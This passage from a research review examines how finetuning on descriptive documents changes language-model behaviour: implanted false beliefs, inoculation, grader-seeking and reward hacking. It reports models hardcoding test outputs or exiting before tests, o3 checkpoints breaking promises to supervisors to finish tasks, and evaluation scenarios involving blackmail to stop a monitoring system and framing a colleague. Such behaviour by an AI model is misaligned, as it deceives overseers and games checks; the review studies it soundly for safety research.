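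An invented world keeps a model's earlier knowledge out of the experiment, but it also removes support that real values would have. Pretraining text discusses honesty and harm at length and gives many reasons to care about them, but no reason to care how many times a fictional crew has deferred a voyage. A principle with support from pretraining might resist 164 contrary examples better than the charter did. However, the charter has the advantage of giving exactly one right answer, while a vague principle leaves a model more room to treat it as not applying.

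Baines and colleagues used published methods and expect that leading developers have better ones. When they repeated the experiments by Li and colleagues, the results were somewhat more favorable to documents, which weakened the effect of contradictory examples but did not prevent it. Unlike the main test, a real training pipeline would also contain many examples that clearly show the intended behavior. But the team varied the balance of examples and the amount of documents separately, and the balance mattered much more.

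If models learn wording rather than facts, these results are mostly as expected, since examples decided the behavior and the model could still recite the charter. The 53-point advantage with ambiguous examples is harder to explain on this view, because the documents must have produced it. Defenders of the view can reply that many documents contained worked cases. In the experiment on Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, worked cases accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage, and description accounted for the other 15 points, in a single run.

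Too little text or too small a model is a good explanation for weak transfer when no examples contradict the documents. The effect grew with the amount of text, and the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed none. After training on 8,192 examples that all favored the charter, that model chose the right crew about 95 percent of the time, so it could work through a docket but had trouble learning from descriptions. When examples contradicted the documents, however, a billion tokens did little better than 190 million, so further scaling seems unlikely to change much.

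If the models had the knowledge and the test failed to draw it out, a suitable cue should bring the charter back. The team tried several cues on the Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. Reminding it that it was an AI dispatcher made no significant difference, and neither did telling it to follow the charter, which the prompt named. Only a prompt that spelled out all the rules did, and a model can follow such a prompt without having learned anything from the documents. If the knowledge was still there, a model that had switched to profit should also return to the charter after fewer examples than a control needs to learn it. The team did not test this.

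## Changes that show only after more training or inside the model

A model that scores no better than a control after training on descriptions may still learn differently from its next round of training. Baines and colleagues did not test for this, but other teams have. Another group compared a model's internal states before and after training on documents.

### A reward that only some models find

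In the last experiment of *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues finetuned two copies of Llama 7B. They trained one on 300 paraphrased descriptions of each of ten chatbots, including the German-speaking Pangolin. They trained the other on the same text without the Pangolin descriptions, so the two sets differed by less than 10 percent. Neither set included demonstrations of Pangolin's behavior.

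The team then gave both versions reinforcement learning on English prompts that asked for a film review and named Pangolin. The reward for a reply *y* was

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{german}(y).$$

The first term is a classifier's probability, between 0 and 1, that the review is positive. The second is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 if not. An English review gets at most 1 point, while any German reply gets at least 10. The prompt contains no hint of this.

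After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, the model finetuned on text about Pangolin replied in German 88 percent of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. The control learned to write increasingly positive reviews but never learned to reply in German, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. These are averages over 50 runs, ten reinforcement learning seeds for each of five finetuning seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. German replies account for 8.8 points of the 9.16, which leaves about 0.4 for sentiment, less than half of what the control earned.

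Reinforcement learning can strengthen a reply only if the model sometimes produces it. In the earlier direct test, which used a different prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered as Pangolin in German 9 percent of the time. The starting rate can be far lower. The descriptions also said that Narwhal speaks Spanish, and before reinforcement learning the model replied as Narwhal in Spanish about 0.01 percent of the time. A test with 100 questions would almost always miss a rate that low, but a training run that sampled 50,000 replies would include about five such replies, which a large reward could strengthen.

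This result contradicts the strictest version of the view that models learn only wording, under which the descriptions should not have sped up learning. But a loose association between Pangolin's name and German would be enough to produce it. Narwhal's Spanish rose only to 0.15 percent, whereas it should have risen sharply if reinforcement learning had taught the model to act on descriptions in general. The model also began to use some German when playing other chatbots, though much less often than as Pangolin.

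### Documents that change what examples teach

In Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, too, the two copies differed only in the documents they were trained on, but the shared training used supervised examples instead of a reward. The same transcripts taught both copies the same choices about cheese, so a test on that subject would have been a poor way to tell them apart, and the difference appeared only on other subjects.

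In the cheese experiment, the documents explained the behavior in the examples. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether later examples can bring out a behavior that the examples never show. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three fictional characters, who have two traits each. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity, and Acaciawl likes owls and acacia trees. The team mixed the documents with ordinary web text, trained Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b on the mixture, and then finetuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the traits.

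Models trained only on the documents never showed the second trait, and neither did models finetuned only on the first trait. Models given both kinds of training showed it in 23 to 93 percent of answers, depending on the model and character. One such model, whose finetuning examples taught it only to explain science like a rubber duck, also urged users to let their friendships fade.

The zero result after training on the documents alone is not very surprising, because the test questions never mentioned Ducky. A model asked about friendship had no reason to answer as a character from a story. Hahm and colleagues therefore instructed the document-trained Qwen model to show the first trait, with no further training. The second trait then appeared in 45 to 56 percent of its answers, and in none of the answers from a model that had not read the documents. The original test had missed something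 the model could already do.

To check whether any finetuning would bring out the second trait, the team trained the Qwen model on similar but different behaviors, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics. The second trait then appeared in 0 to 10 percent of answers, compared with 49 to 93 percent after the matching examples. Some of this selectivity probably came directly from the documents, because the outline for the Acaciawl documents included the claim that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. The models may have learned this stated rule about which traits go together, which would still be transfer from descriptions, but less spontaneous.

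Links between traits could also form a chain. The team added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document linked whisky to the rubber-duck style, yet after finetuning on that style, the model recommended whisky in 64 percent of its answers. The figures for the other two characters were 71 and 100 percent. In contrast, Balesni and colleagues' models could not join two separately learned facts in a single immediate answer. Finetuning takes many steps, so it may first bring out the trait that the two sets of documents share, and that trait may then bring out the one at the end of the chain. Hahm and colleagues did not test this explanation.

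Each rate comes from ten questions, sampled ten times each. The error bars cover variation between samples, not between training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast with zero is large enough to hold despite that uncertainty.

### Documents that limit what a model learns

Documents can also reduce what a model learns from later training. Developers sometimes have to train on useful but flawed examples. To keep the flaws from spreading to other settings, they can use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable there. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to put this message into documents.

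The team added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents describing AIs that misbehave inside a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, and behave well outside it. The token had no earlier meaning, so whatever the model associated with it had to come from these documents. Next, they gave the model general chat training that never mentioned the mode. Finally, they finetuned it on about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt that placed the model in quarantine mode. They tested it without the token.

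| | Risky advice | Other misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documents, before training on risky advice | 0% | 2% |
| Read the documents, after training on risky advice | 21% | 17% |
| No documents, after the same training | 49% | 41% |

The control was finetuned on the same prompts, but with the marker spelled out in ordinary tokens and no documents explaining its meaning. The gap of 24 to 28 points therefore comes from the documents and the new token together. Before finetuning on the risky examples, the model trained on the documents almost never misbehaved, so a test at that stage would have revealed little about how it would respond to them.

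It is less clear how much of the effect depends on what the documents state. The team also wrote versions in which quarantine mode had harmless effects, such as making the AI relate every question to baking. These lowered risky advice by about 9 points on average and other misbehavior by about 13, compared with about 32 and 20 for the versions about unsafe behavior. So roughly two-thirds of the reduction in misbehavior outside the training topic appeared even when the documents did not mention unsafe behavior. Most of the documents also contained a sample conversation with a note explaining it, so they were not pure descriptions.

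A cue could undo much of the protection. When the test prompt said in ordinary words, without the new token, that the model was in "quarantine mode", risky advice rose from 21 to 51 percent. Before the finetuning, the same prompt had no effect. The rise suggests that the cue brought out hidden knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about the documents than the comparison with the control. The prompt also resembled the ones used in the finetuning, and inoculation prompting leaks in the same way without any documents.

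O'Brien and colleagues call their method sensitive to its configuration. It worked best at 300 million tokens and less well at 1.8 billion. The same recipe did not work reliably in a 30-billion-parameter model, and in a 550-billion-parameter model it reduced misbehavior overall but did not reduce risky advice. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on the rest. Other attempts to inoculate models through documents have failed outright.

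### Opposite documents and the missing control

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether models do what users and developers want or what they expect the grader to reward. The grader is the automated process that scores answers in reinforcement learning. Because the two motives usually lead to the same behavior, the team separated them by training one copy of a model on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. The documents are among the most purely descriptive in this literature because they described only what each party wants, never what an AI did about it.

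In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking the promise. The team used two checkpoints (saved versions) from the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, both taken before any safety training.

| Documents state that the grader rewards | Early checkpoint breaks promise | Late checkpoint breaks promise |
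|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it was trained on any documents. A team that trained it only on documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task, then compared it with the untrained version, would have found almost no effect. Comparing it instead with a version trained on the opposite documents shows a 78-point difference. The test was adequate in this example, but using the untrained version as the control would have hidden the transfer.

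The early checkpoint, trained on the same documents, showed a gap of only 16 points. It may have learned the facts less well, but the team found evidence against this. In a parallel experiment on coding style, beliefs about the grader had a growing effect during reinforcement learning, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, had about the same effect throughout. If the model had become better at learning from documents in general, both effects should have grown. Training that rewards cheating also increased the influence of the grader's preferences. On one style choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points in gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on unit tests.

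These results add a reason for weak transfer that the three main explanations leave out. A model can know what a grader or an employer prefers and still not change its behavior, because nothing in its earlier training makes it act on that party's preference. When the training data describes such preferences, a small effect is as much evidence about the model's motives as about how well it learned the description.

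The models could write out their reasoning, and in published examples they recalled the documents while doing so, so the experiments do not test out-of-context reasoning in the strict sense. The team also had to adjust the recipe many times. With early versions, models could state the facts when asked but often did not bring them up during tasks. To make the facts more prominent, the team left out the document markers and ordinary web text that Slocum and colleagues had used to make facts less prominent. Recall still stayed low in some of the coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that a null result on a new model might reflect a poor set of documents instead of the absence of the motive.

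### Reading the topic from the difference

Researchers can also look for a change in the model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces for every token, without asking the model anything. Finetuning alters these numbers even on text unrelated to the training documents.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the finetuned version of a model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They took the activations of a middle layer at each of the first five tokens, subtracted the original's from the finetuned model's, and averaged over the samples:

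$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right).$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the list of activations at token *j* of sample *i*. Averaging cancels whatever is specific to one sample and keeps the shift that finetuning adds everywhere.

The team turned the difference into words in two main ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, then checked which words the model gave the highest probability. For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also scaled the difference up and added it to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated request. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about cakes answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something like a baking manual.

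They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been finetuned on. Twenty of the models had false facts implanted through synthetic documents. The agent identified the broad subject for 91 percent of the models after at most five questions, while an agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 percent, even with 50 questions. For details, such as the particular false facts, the rates were 30 percent for the first agent and 1 percent for the chat-only agent.

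A tester who relied on conversation would therefore have missed the change. But the method is best at recovering the subject of a model's documents, and knowing that they were about baking does not show that the model will set an oven to 450°F. The difference is present on any text, including news reports and recipes, whereas a usable fact should affect the model when the fact is relevant.

The researchers explain the trace as overfitting, which is another reason for caution. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always leaning toward cakes. To test this, the researchers took the part of the finetuned model's activations that lay along the difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's values. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three,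 as expected if the trace were overfitting.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. With 40,000 documents, adding a tenth as much web text already weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. Belief in the implanted facts also fell, clearly in a small Llama model but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Those two kept most of the belief after the readable trace had mostly disappeared, so they must use something besides the trace to answer questions about the facts. Neither a strong trace nor a missing one therefore settles whether a model has usable knowledge.

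Real training text is far more varied than 40,000 documents about cakes. Broad training of the kind used for chat assistants left little or no readable trace, and the team advises against using narrowly finetuned models as stand-ins for broadly trained ones. Midtraining that mixes documents with an equal amount of pretraining text, as in Baines et al. and O'Brien et al., should also leave weaker traces.

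Changing a model's activations and observing its behavior gives better evidence than only reading the activations. Hahm and colleagues extracted the direction in the network that corresponds to liking owls and added it to a model trained on documents about Acaciawl. The model then also expressed a preference for acacia trees in up to 60 percent of its answers. The equivalent figures for Quanquer and Ducky were up to 90 and 70 percent, and a model not trained on the documents showed no such effect. The effect appeared only at certain layers and strengths, which the team found by trying many. Still, it shows that training on the documents had created a link that could change the model's answers.

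### How often the test missed the knowledge

Most of the controlled experiments that looked for a hidden change after training on documents found one. Berglund and colleagues found it in the Llama model, and Hahm and colleagues found it for all three characters in both models. O'Brien and colleagues found it clearly at one of three model sizes. GPT-4o learned the style of the invented chatbot Axolotl faster after training on documents about it, but GPT-4o mini did not. These results probably overstate how often documents leave a hidden change, because several of the teams adjusted their documents or settings until the method worked, and experiments that find nothing are less likely to be published.

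The hidden changes also differed in kind. Hahm and colleagues' prompting result is the best example of knowledge that a test missed, since an ordinary instruction revealed it. Pangolin's German may have begun as a faint tendency that a reward strengthened. O'Brien and colleagues' documents affected how the model learned from later examples, which is a real effect of descriptions but not a behavior that better questions could have revealed before that training.

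In all of these experiments, the later training rewarded or demonstrated something that the documents had already described. When later examples contradicted the documents, as when 2 percent of the shipping examples favored profit, Baines and colleagues could not restore the charter's effect with reminders. There is therefore good evidence that tests miss knowledge when a model's later training agrees with what it read, but little evidence that they do when later training works against it.

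## Implanted beliefs that pass the tests but do not steer later learning

Ordinary tests can miss a change that descriptions have made, but they can also make a change look larger than it was. The second error is harder to notice because a team that gets the result it hoped for has little reason to look further. If a model answers every question as though it holds an implanted belief, its developers will probably expect it to learn from later training as a believer would. In a 2026 experiment on reward hacking, a model gave all the right answers, but later training moved it in the wrong direction.

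### Three signs of a deep belief

Slocum and colleagues wanted to tell whether models believed the implanted false facts or only parroted them. They call a belief deep if it resembles knowledge from pretraining in three respects: the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

The researchers tested whether the model used the claim that cakes bake at 450°F by asking for code for a smart oven, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The baking temperature affects all three answers, though they didn't ask about it directly. They challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, by asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and by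 having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

For the internal test, they trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. An implanted claim passed if the classifier labeled it true and the real fact false. For a stricter version, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a model with 8 billion parameters. They searched for any single direction in the activations that separated false claims from true ones, then tested it on a subject they had left out of the search.

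The table lists the kinds of claim from the most to the least plausible.

| Kind of claim | Example | Used in related tasks | Kept when challenged | Looks true inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes, though the untrained model often leaned the same way | Yes | Yes, even on the strict test |
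| False but conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes on the simple test, and for three of five claims on the strict one |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Mostly | Only on the simple test |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Less often | Often not | Often not |

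The model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A tester who gave it only the physics problems would have concluded that it held the belief.

The team implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to 1,200 tokens while questioning its own knowledge. More thinking did not consistently weaken the beliefs, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. It may never have learned to use its reasoning in this way.

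Two methods that take less compute did worse. A technique that overwrites single associations directly in the network failed on almost every test. A persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote, got the model to use the claim in related tasks, and the simple classifier labeled the claim true. But the model gave up the claim under pressure, so a classifier can label a claim true even when the model will soon abandon it.

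The documents implanted beliefs even when they were labeled as false. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each one stating that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Training on conversations in which the system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend otherwise did prevent belief. Once the team removed that prompt, the model no longer endorsed the claim. The team suspects that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

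### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

Beliefs supplied in the prompt are a useful comparison. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested them with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with each document's fact stated in the instructions. The team then put a new false fact in the instructions and counted the model as believing it only if the model acted on it without citing the instructions as the source.

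The trained model used most kinds of new facts nearly as often as models trained only on documents about that one fact, both on questions about consequences and on rough estimates. It gave up the facts more easily than those models when challenged. A simulated user asked whether it was sure, then claimed that authoritative references stated the opposite. After both rebuttals, the original model still held the false fact in 0.6 percent of conversations and the trained model in 47 percent. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source, raised the trained model's figure to 55 percent.

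The trained model's activations suggested a firmer belief than this. The team used a method that translates a layer's activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. Just after the original model read a false fact in its instructions, the count averaged 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. In the trained model, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the false fact no longer looked different from a true one on this measure. Yet the trained model conceded in about half of its arguments, and its count for a fact did not predict whether it would give up that fact.

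Training a model on documents about one false fact can also make it more likely to accept other invented things as real, which may inflate its scores on belief tests. The team asked models whether certain things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model put the probability that the invented things were real at under 1 percent. Models trained on documents about a single false fact put it at 34 percent on average, while their confidence in real things hardly changed. Some of what looks like belief in one claim may be a general tendency to accept unfamiliar claims.

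### Teaching a model that reward hacking is acceptable

These tests all examine a model without training it further, so they don't measure how a belief affects what the model learns next. The beliefs were also isolated facts about the world, whereas a developer who wants to shape an AI's character needs to implant beliefs about how an AI should act. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested a belief of that kind and followed it through further training.

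Learning to reward hack in reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment, and inoculation prompting prevents much of it. Jose and Stastny at Redwood Research asked whether training on documents beforehand could do the same. This would help when a developer does not control the later training, or when the message is too long for a prompt.

The researchers generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, describing a world in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their training environments. One document is a fake *Scientific American* article from 2035 about how the industry came to value AIs that find loopholes. The researchers mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web texts and trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

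The team then tested the belief in eleven ways, most adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The trained model expressed the belief significantly more often than the original in every group of tests, including when a second model argued against it. It also judged its own reward hacks more favorably, and its average approval of them was higher than that of the original model under one of the two inoculation prompts.

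The reinforcement learning used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong test cases, so an honest solution would fail. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected outputs into its code. The prompt described both tricks. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to hack did so almost every time, with or without the documents.

The misalignment measure averaged ten scores. Eight came from long conversations in which an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behavior. The other two came from scenarios with an email inbox. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from going live. In the other, it could frame a colleague for a violation to expand its own role.

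| Condition | Average misalignment after learning to hack |
|---|---|
| No documents, no inoculation prompt | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| No documents, inoculation prompt | About the same as runs that never learned to hack |
| Documents, no inoculation prompt | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

The documents had the opposite of the intended effect. Hacking models trained on them scored worse on all ten measures than hacking models that were not, and the two groups' score ranges don't overlap. The inoculation prompts, which made the same point in a few lines, worked. They still worked on the model trained on the documents, although one became unreliable.

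### How much of the harm came from learning to hack

The ranges overstate how badly the documents steered learning, because the model that had read them was already worse on one measure before any reinforcement learning. Its rate of misaligned responses in the blackmail scenario had risen from about 0 to about 90 percent. That scenario makes up a tenth of the average, so the model's overall score was about 0.36 before it learned to hack, compared with about 0.24 for the original. The team is unsure why the documents had this effect and notes that critics have called such scenarios unrealistic.

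Jose and Stastny therefore repeated the analysis without the blackmail scenario.

| Average of the other nine scores | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

Learning to hack did about four times as much damage to the model that had read the documents as to the model that had not. When the model that had read them trained on repaired tasks, which it could not hack, its score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from hacking rather than from further training. The table also shows that hacking alone added only 0.033 on these nine measures, so the documents could have produced only a small improvement even if they had worked completely, whereas the harm was large enough to see easily.

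Two simpler explanations, extra practice at hacking and training text too concentrated on one subject, don't work. The model trained on the documents did learn to hack sooner, but a run changes little once the model hacks on every attempt, and misalignment stayed level from that point on. When the team raised the share of ordinary text from 50 to 90 and then 99 percent, misalignment before reinforcement learning rose slightly.

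Jose and Stastny's explanation is that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment that they were meant to weaken. Pretraining text mostly treats reward hacking as a warning sign. Tens of thousands more documents about reward hacking and AI safety, however favorable, may have made the association between the two stronger. OpenAI also suspected that its documents made AI misconduct more salient, but in that case the salience helped.

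Another possibility is that the model believed the documents and saw its own hacks as the bad kind because it did not report them. The article from 2035 praises AIs that find loopholes "and tell us about them", and one of the multiple-choice tests concerns an AI that writes its developers a detailed report on the flaw it exploited. The programming tasks rewarded hacks without any such report. The trained model approved of its own hacks when asked, which counts against this explanation but does not show what influenced it while it was writing code. Højmark and colleagues' models could likewise state what they had read about a grader without bringing it up during a task. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific hacks in their environment might have worked better.

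### Adding an association and overriding one

To check whether documents can steer what a model learns from reward hacking at all, Jose and Stastny ran the same procedure with a different claim. They wrote about 19,000 documents, or 59 million tokens, stating that AIs that reward hack also tend toward consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. One is a museum label about a study that found a correlation of 0.89 between the two traits across 137 models. Teaching the original model to hack barely changed how often it gave consequentialist reasons on a set of moral dilemmas, so the two traits were not strongly linked in that model.

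Training on the documents alone also made little difference. But the model that was trained on the documents and then learned to hack gave consequentialist reasons much more often than the others. Nothing in the programming tasks concerned ethics, so the documents must have determined what else the model learned from the tasks. Li and colleagues' documents about cheese had steered learning in a similar way.

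Jose and Stastny conclude that documents, in the amounts they used, can add a new association that shapes later learning but cannot override an old one of similar depth. Other results fit this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues had some success inoculating a model through documents when they attached the message to a new token with no earlier meaning. Slocum and colleagues found that claims contradicting basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. Jose and Stastny also cite Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, who found no improvement in alignment when they added documents to character training on conversations.

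But the two experiments differ in more than whether the association was new. The reward hacking documents were meant to stop a model from generalizing, while the consequentialism documents gave it something extra to generalize to. The first test measured conduct in conversations and scenarios, and the second measured the reasons a model gave for moral choices, which were easier to change in earlier experiments. Jose and Stastny point out that the reward hacking documents also added an association, between reward hacking and helpfulness. Varying only the strength of the existing link, from none to very strong, would test their account better.

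The experiment used one model and one training environment, and reward hacking may be an unusual subject because pretraining text discusses it often and connects it with many kinds of bad behavior. The largest uncertainty is the amount of training text. Two hundred million tokens is at least 40 times the amount at which belief appeared in the work of Slocum and colleagues, but it is tiny compared with pretraining and probably small compared with what developers use to teach a model its principles. The team also trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might change the model more deeply. These limits do not remove the mismatch in this model, which passed eleven tests of belief and then generalized in the opposite direction from the belief.

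### Generalization through one constant shift

One simple internal change from training could let a model pass many tests of the same belief. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found such a change behind several well-known successes. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks from earlier work. In one, the model learned to choose the risky option in many scenarios and then had to recognize that it was inclined to take risks. In another, it learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and then had to name the city. In a third, it saw inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3*x* + 2, and had to describe the function.

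They trained low-rank adapters on these tasks. An adapter on one layer adds

$$\Delta(x) = BAx$$

to that layer's output, where *x* is the layer's input and *A* and *B* are small learned matrices. In principle, the addition can be different for every input, and the adapters here could have used 64 independent directions. The team compared the additions on the last 20 tokens of a training example with those on the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along a single direction. The adapter was doing roughly what a steering vector does, which is to add the same list of numbers to the activations whatever the text is about.

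The team then discarded the adapter and trained a single steering vector from scratch. The vector matched or outperformed the adapters on the risk, city and function tasks. For the model trained to be cautious, the words closest to the adapter's shift included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for reduction in several other languages.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already has an internal representation of the concept, such as caution or Tokyo, with many abilities connected to it. They propose that training finds a shift toward that representation, which brings the connected abilities with it. The model does generalize to new questions, but it may do so without joining separate facts, and the generalization depends on the concept already being there. For cities and functions, the shift applied only where the code name appeared, and training again from a different seed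 gave a noticeably different vector.

The account is incomplete for behavior that must depend on a condition. The team trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Both the adapters and the steering vectors learned this almost perfectly for new prompts of the same kind. However, the trained models did worse than the original model when asked whether they had such a trigger, so they had learned the behavior without the self-knowledge that earlier work had reported.

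All of these tasks taught by example, so they don't show that descriptions work the same way. Slocum and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. They implanted beliefs successfully with the smallest possible adapters, which can change each weight matrix they modify along only one direction, although this took ten passes through the documents instead of one. But two of the three models that Minder and colleagues tested kept most of an implanted belief after its constant trace had nearly disappeared, which is evidence that they don't.

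A shift toward a concept would also strengthen whatever the model already connects with that concept. If the documents about reward hacking partly caused such a shift, they would have made both reward hacking and its existing association with misalignment more prominent. Jose and Stastny suspect something close to this, but nobody has yet looked for such a shift in their models. Researchers could look for one by comparing activations before and after training on the documents, then subtract it during reinforcement learning to see whether the extra misalignment disappears.

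## How results vary with seeds, prompts and model families

Jose and Stastny ran reinforcement learning four times on a model trained on their documents about reward hacking and five times on a model that was not. Every run in the first group ended up more misaligned than every run in the second. How confident we can be that a result like this would recur depends on how many separately trained models were tested, and many studies of transfer trained only one model per condition.

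### Why the training run is the unit that counts

Asking a trained model more questions makes the estimate of its score more precise. But a claim that training documents change behavior also covers models trained the same way with other seeds, so each training run counts as one observation for that claim, however many questions the model answers.

Baines and colleagues trained four Gemma 3 27B controls for the shipping experiments, and the highest and lowest scores were 17 points apart. Much of that gap is probably chance variation between training runs, since none of the four was trained on text about the charter and their scores show no steady trend with the amount of ordinary text. Treating the controls' decisions as independent observations would make the gap about 14 standard errors, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a real effect.

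A permutation test avoids this mistake by counting each run once. Suppose the reward hacking documents made no difference. The labels on the nine runs would then be arbitrary, and every way of choosing which four carry the label "documents" would be equally likely. The number of ways is

$$\binom{9}{4} = \frac{9!}{4!\,5!} = 126.$$

Only one of the 126 divisions puts the four highest scores together, and it is the one Jose and Stastny observed. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the documents made no difference, is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008. When they left out the blackmail scenario, the p-value rose to 0.016, which means two of the 126 divisions gave a gap at least as large.

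Nine runs split this way cannot give a p-value below 1/126, however large the gap. With fewer runs the limit is higher.

| Runs in the two groups | Possible divisions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

Other tests can give smaller values from three runs, but they rely on an assumption about how scores vary between runs, and three runs are too few to check it.

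The four runs in the documents group also appear to start from a single document-trained model. If so, the 0.008 reflects chance variation in the reinforcement learning but not in the document training, which might have produced a different starting point if repeated. The same caution applies to the 50 runs in which Berglund and colleagues rewarded German replies, because those runs came from only five finetuned models per condition.

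| Study | Training runs per condition |
|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, documents about good and bad AIs | 1 |
| OpenAI, the same kind of documents | 1 |
| Khursheed and colleagues, five-rule constitutions | 1 |
| Baines and colleagues, shipping charter | 1 in most comparisons |
| Berglund and colleagues, seven chatbots | 3 |
| *The Reversal Curse*, invented people | 3 for each model size |
| Jose and Stastny, reward hacking | 4 or 5 |
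| Meinke and Evans, advice about broken objects | 20 |

Most of the single-run studies are about AI character, and these are also the closest to what developers do. They used one run mainly because midtraining a large model takes far more computation than finetuning one on a few thousand sentences. Baines and colleagues repeated their last training stage several times from the same midtrained versions of Gemma 3 12B. This measures random variation from that stage only, and they show the results in a chart without stating how much the runs differed.

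### One wording or many

Of the 2023 results, the one from the two-document chatbot task depends most on wording. GPT-3 succeeded mostly at answering in German, and mostly under one prompt. The one-document result depends less on wording. Berglund and colleagues tried five prompts, and accuracy rose with model size under all of them.

The shipping experiments varied the wording much more. Baines and colleagues had a language model write 100 templates that present a docket as a memo, a letter, a telegraph message, a table and so on. They trained on 90 of these and tested on the other ten. The answers had a fixed form, so the team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on varied answers, with ten forms for each template, and found no major difference. Adding phrases to the training answers that presented the assistant as an AI dispatch clerk, or that credited the decision to the charter,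 also made little difference.

The effect of the charter documents therefore doesn't depend on one phrasing, but all these versions ask the model to assign a crew. Results change far more when the kind of question changes, as when Lin and colleagues let models choose a name from four options instead of writing it.

### Which models show the effect

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the city and function tasks that Wang, Engels and colleagues later repeated on Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model. In both tasks, the training examples jointly imply a fact that no single example states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues finetuned ten GPT-3.5 models on the city task, and on average the models named the right city 56 percent of the time when asked directly, with no written reasoning.

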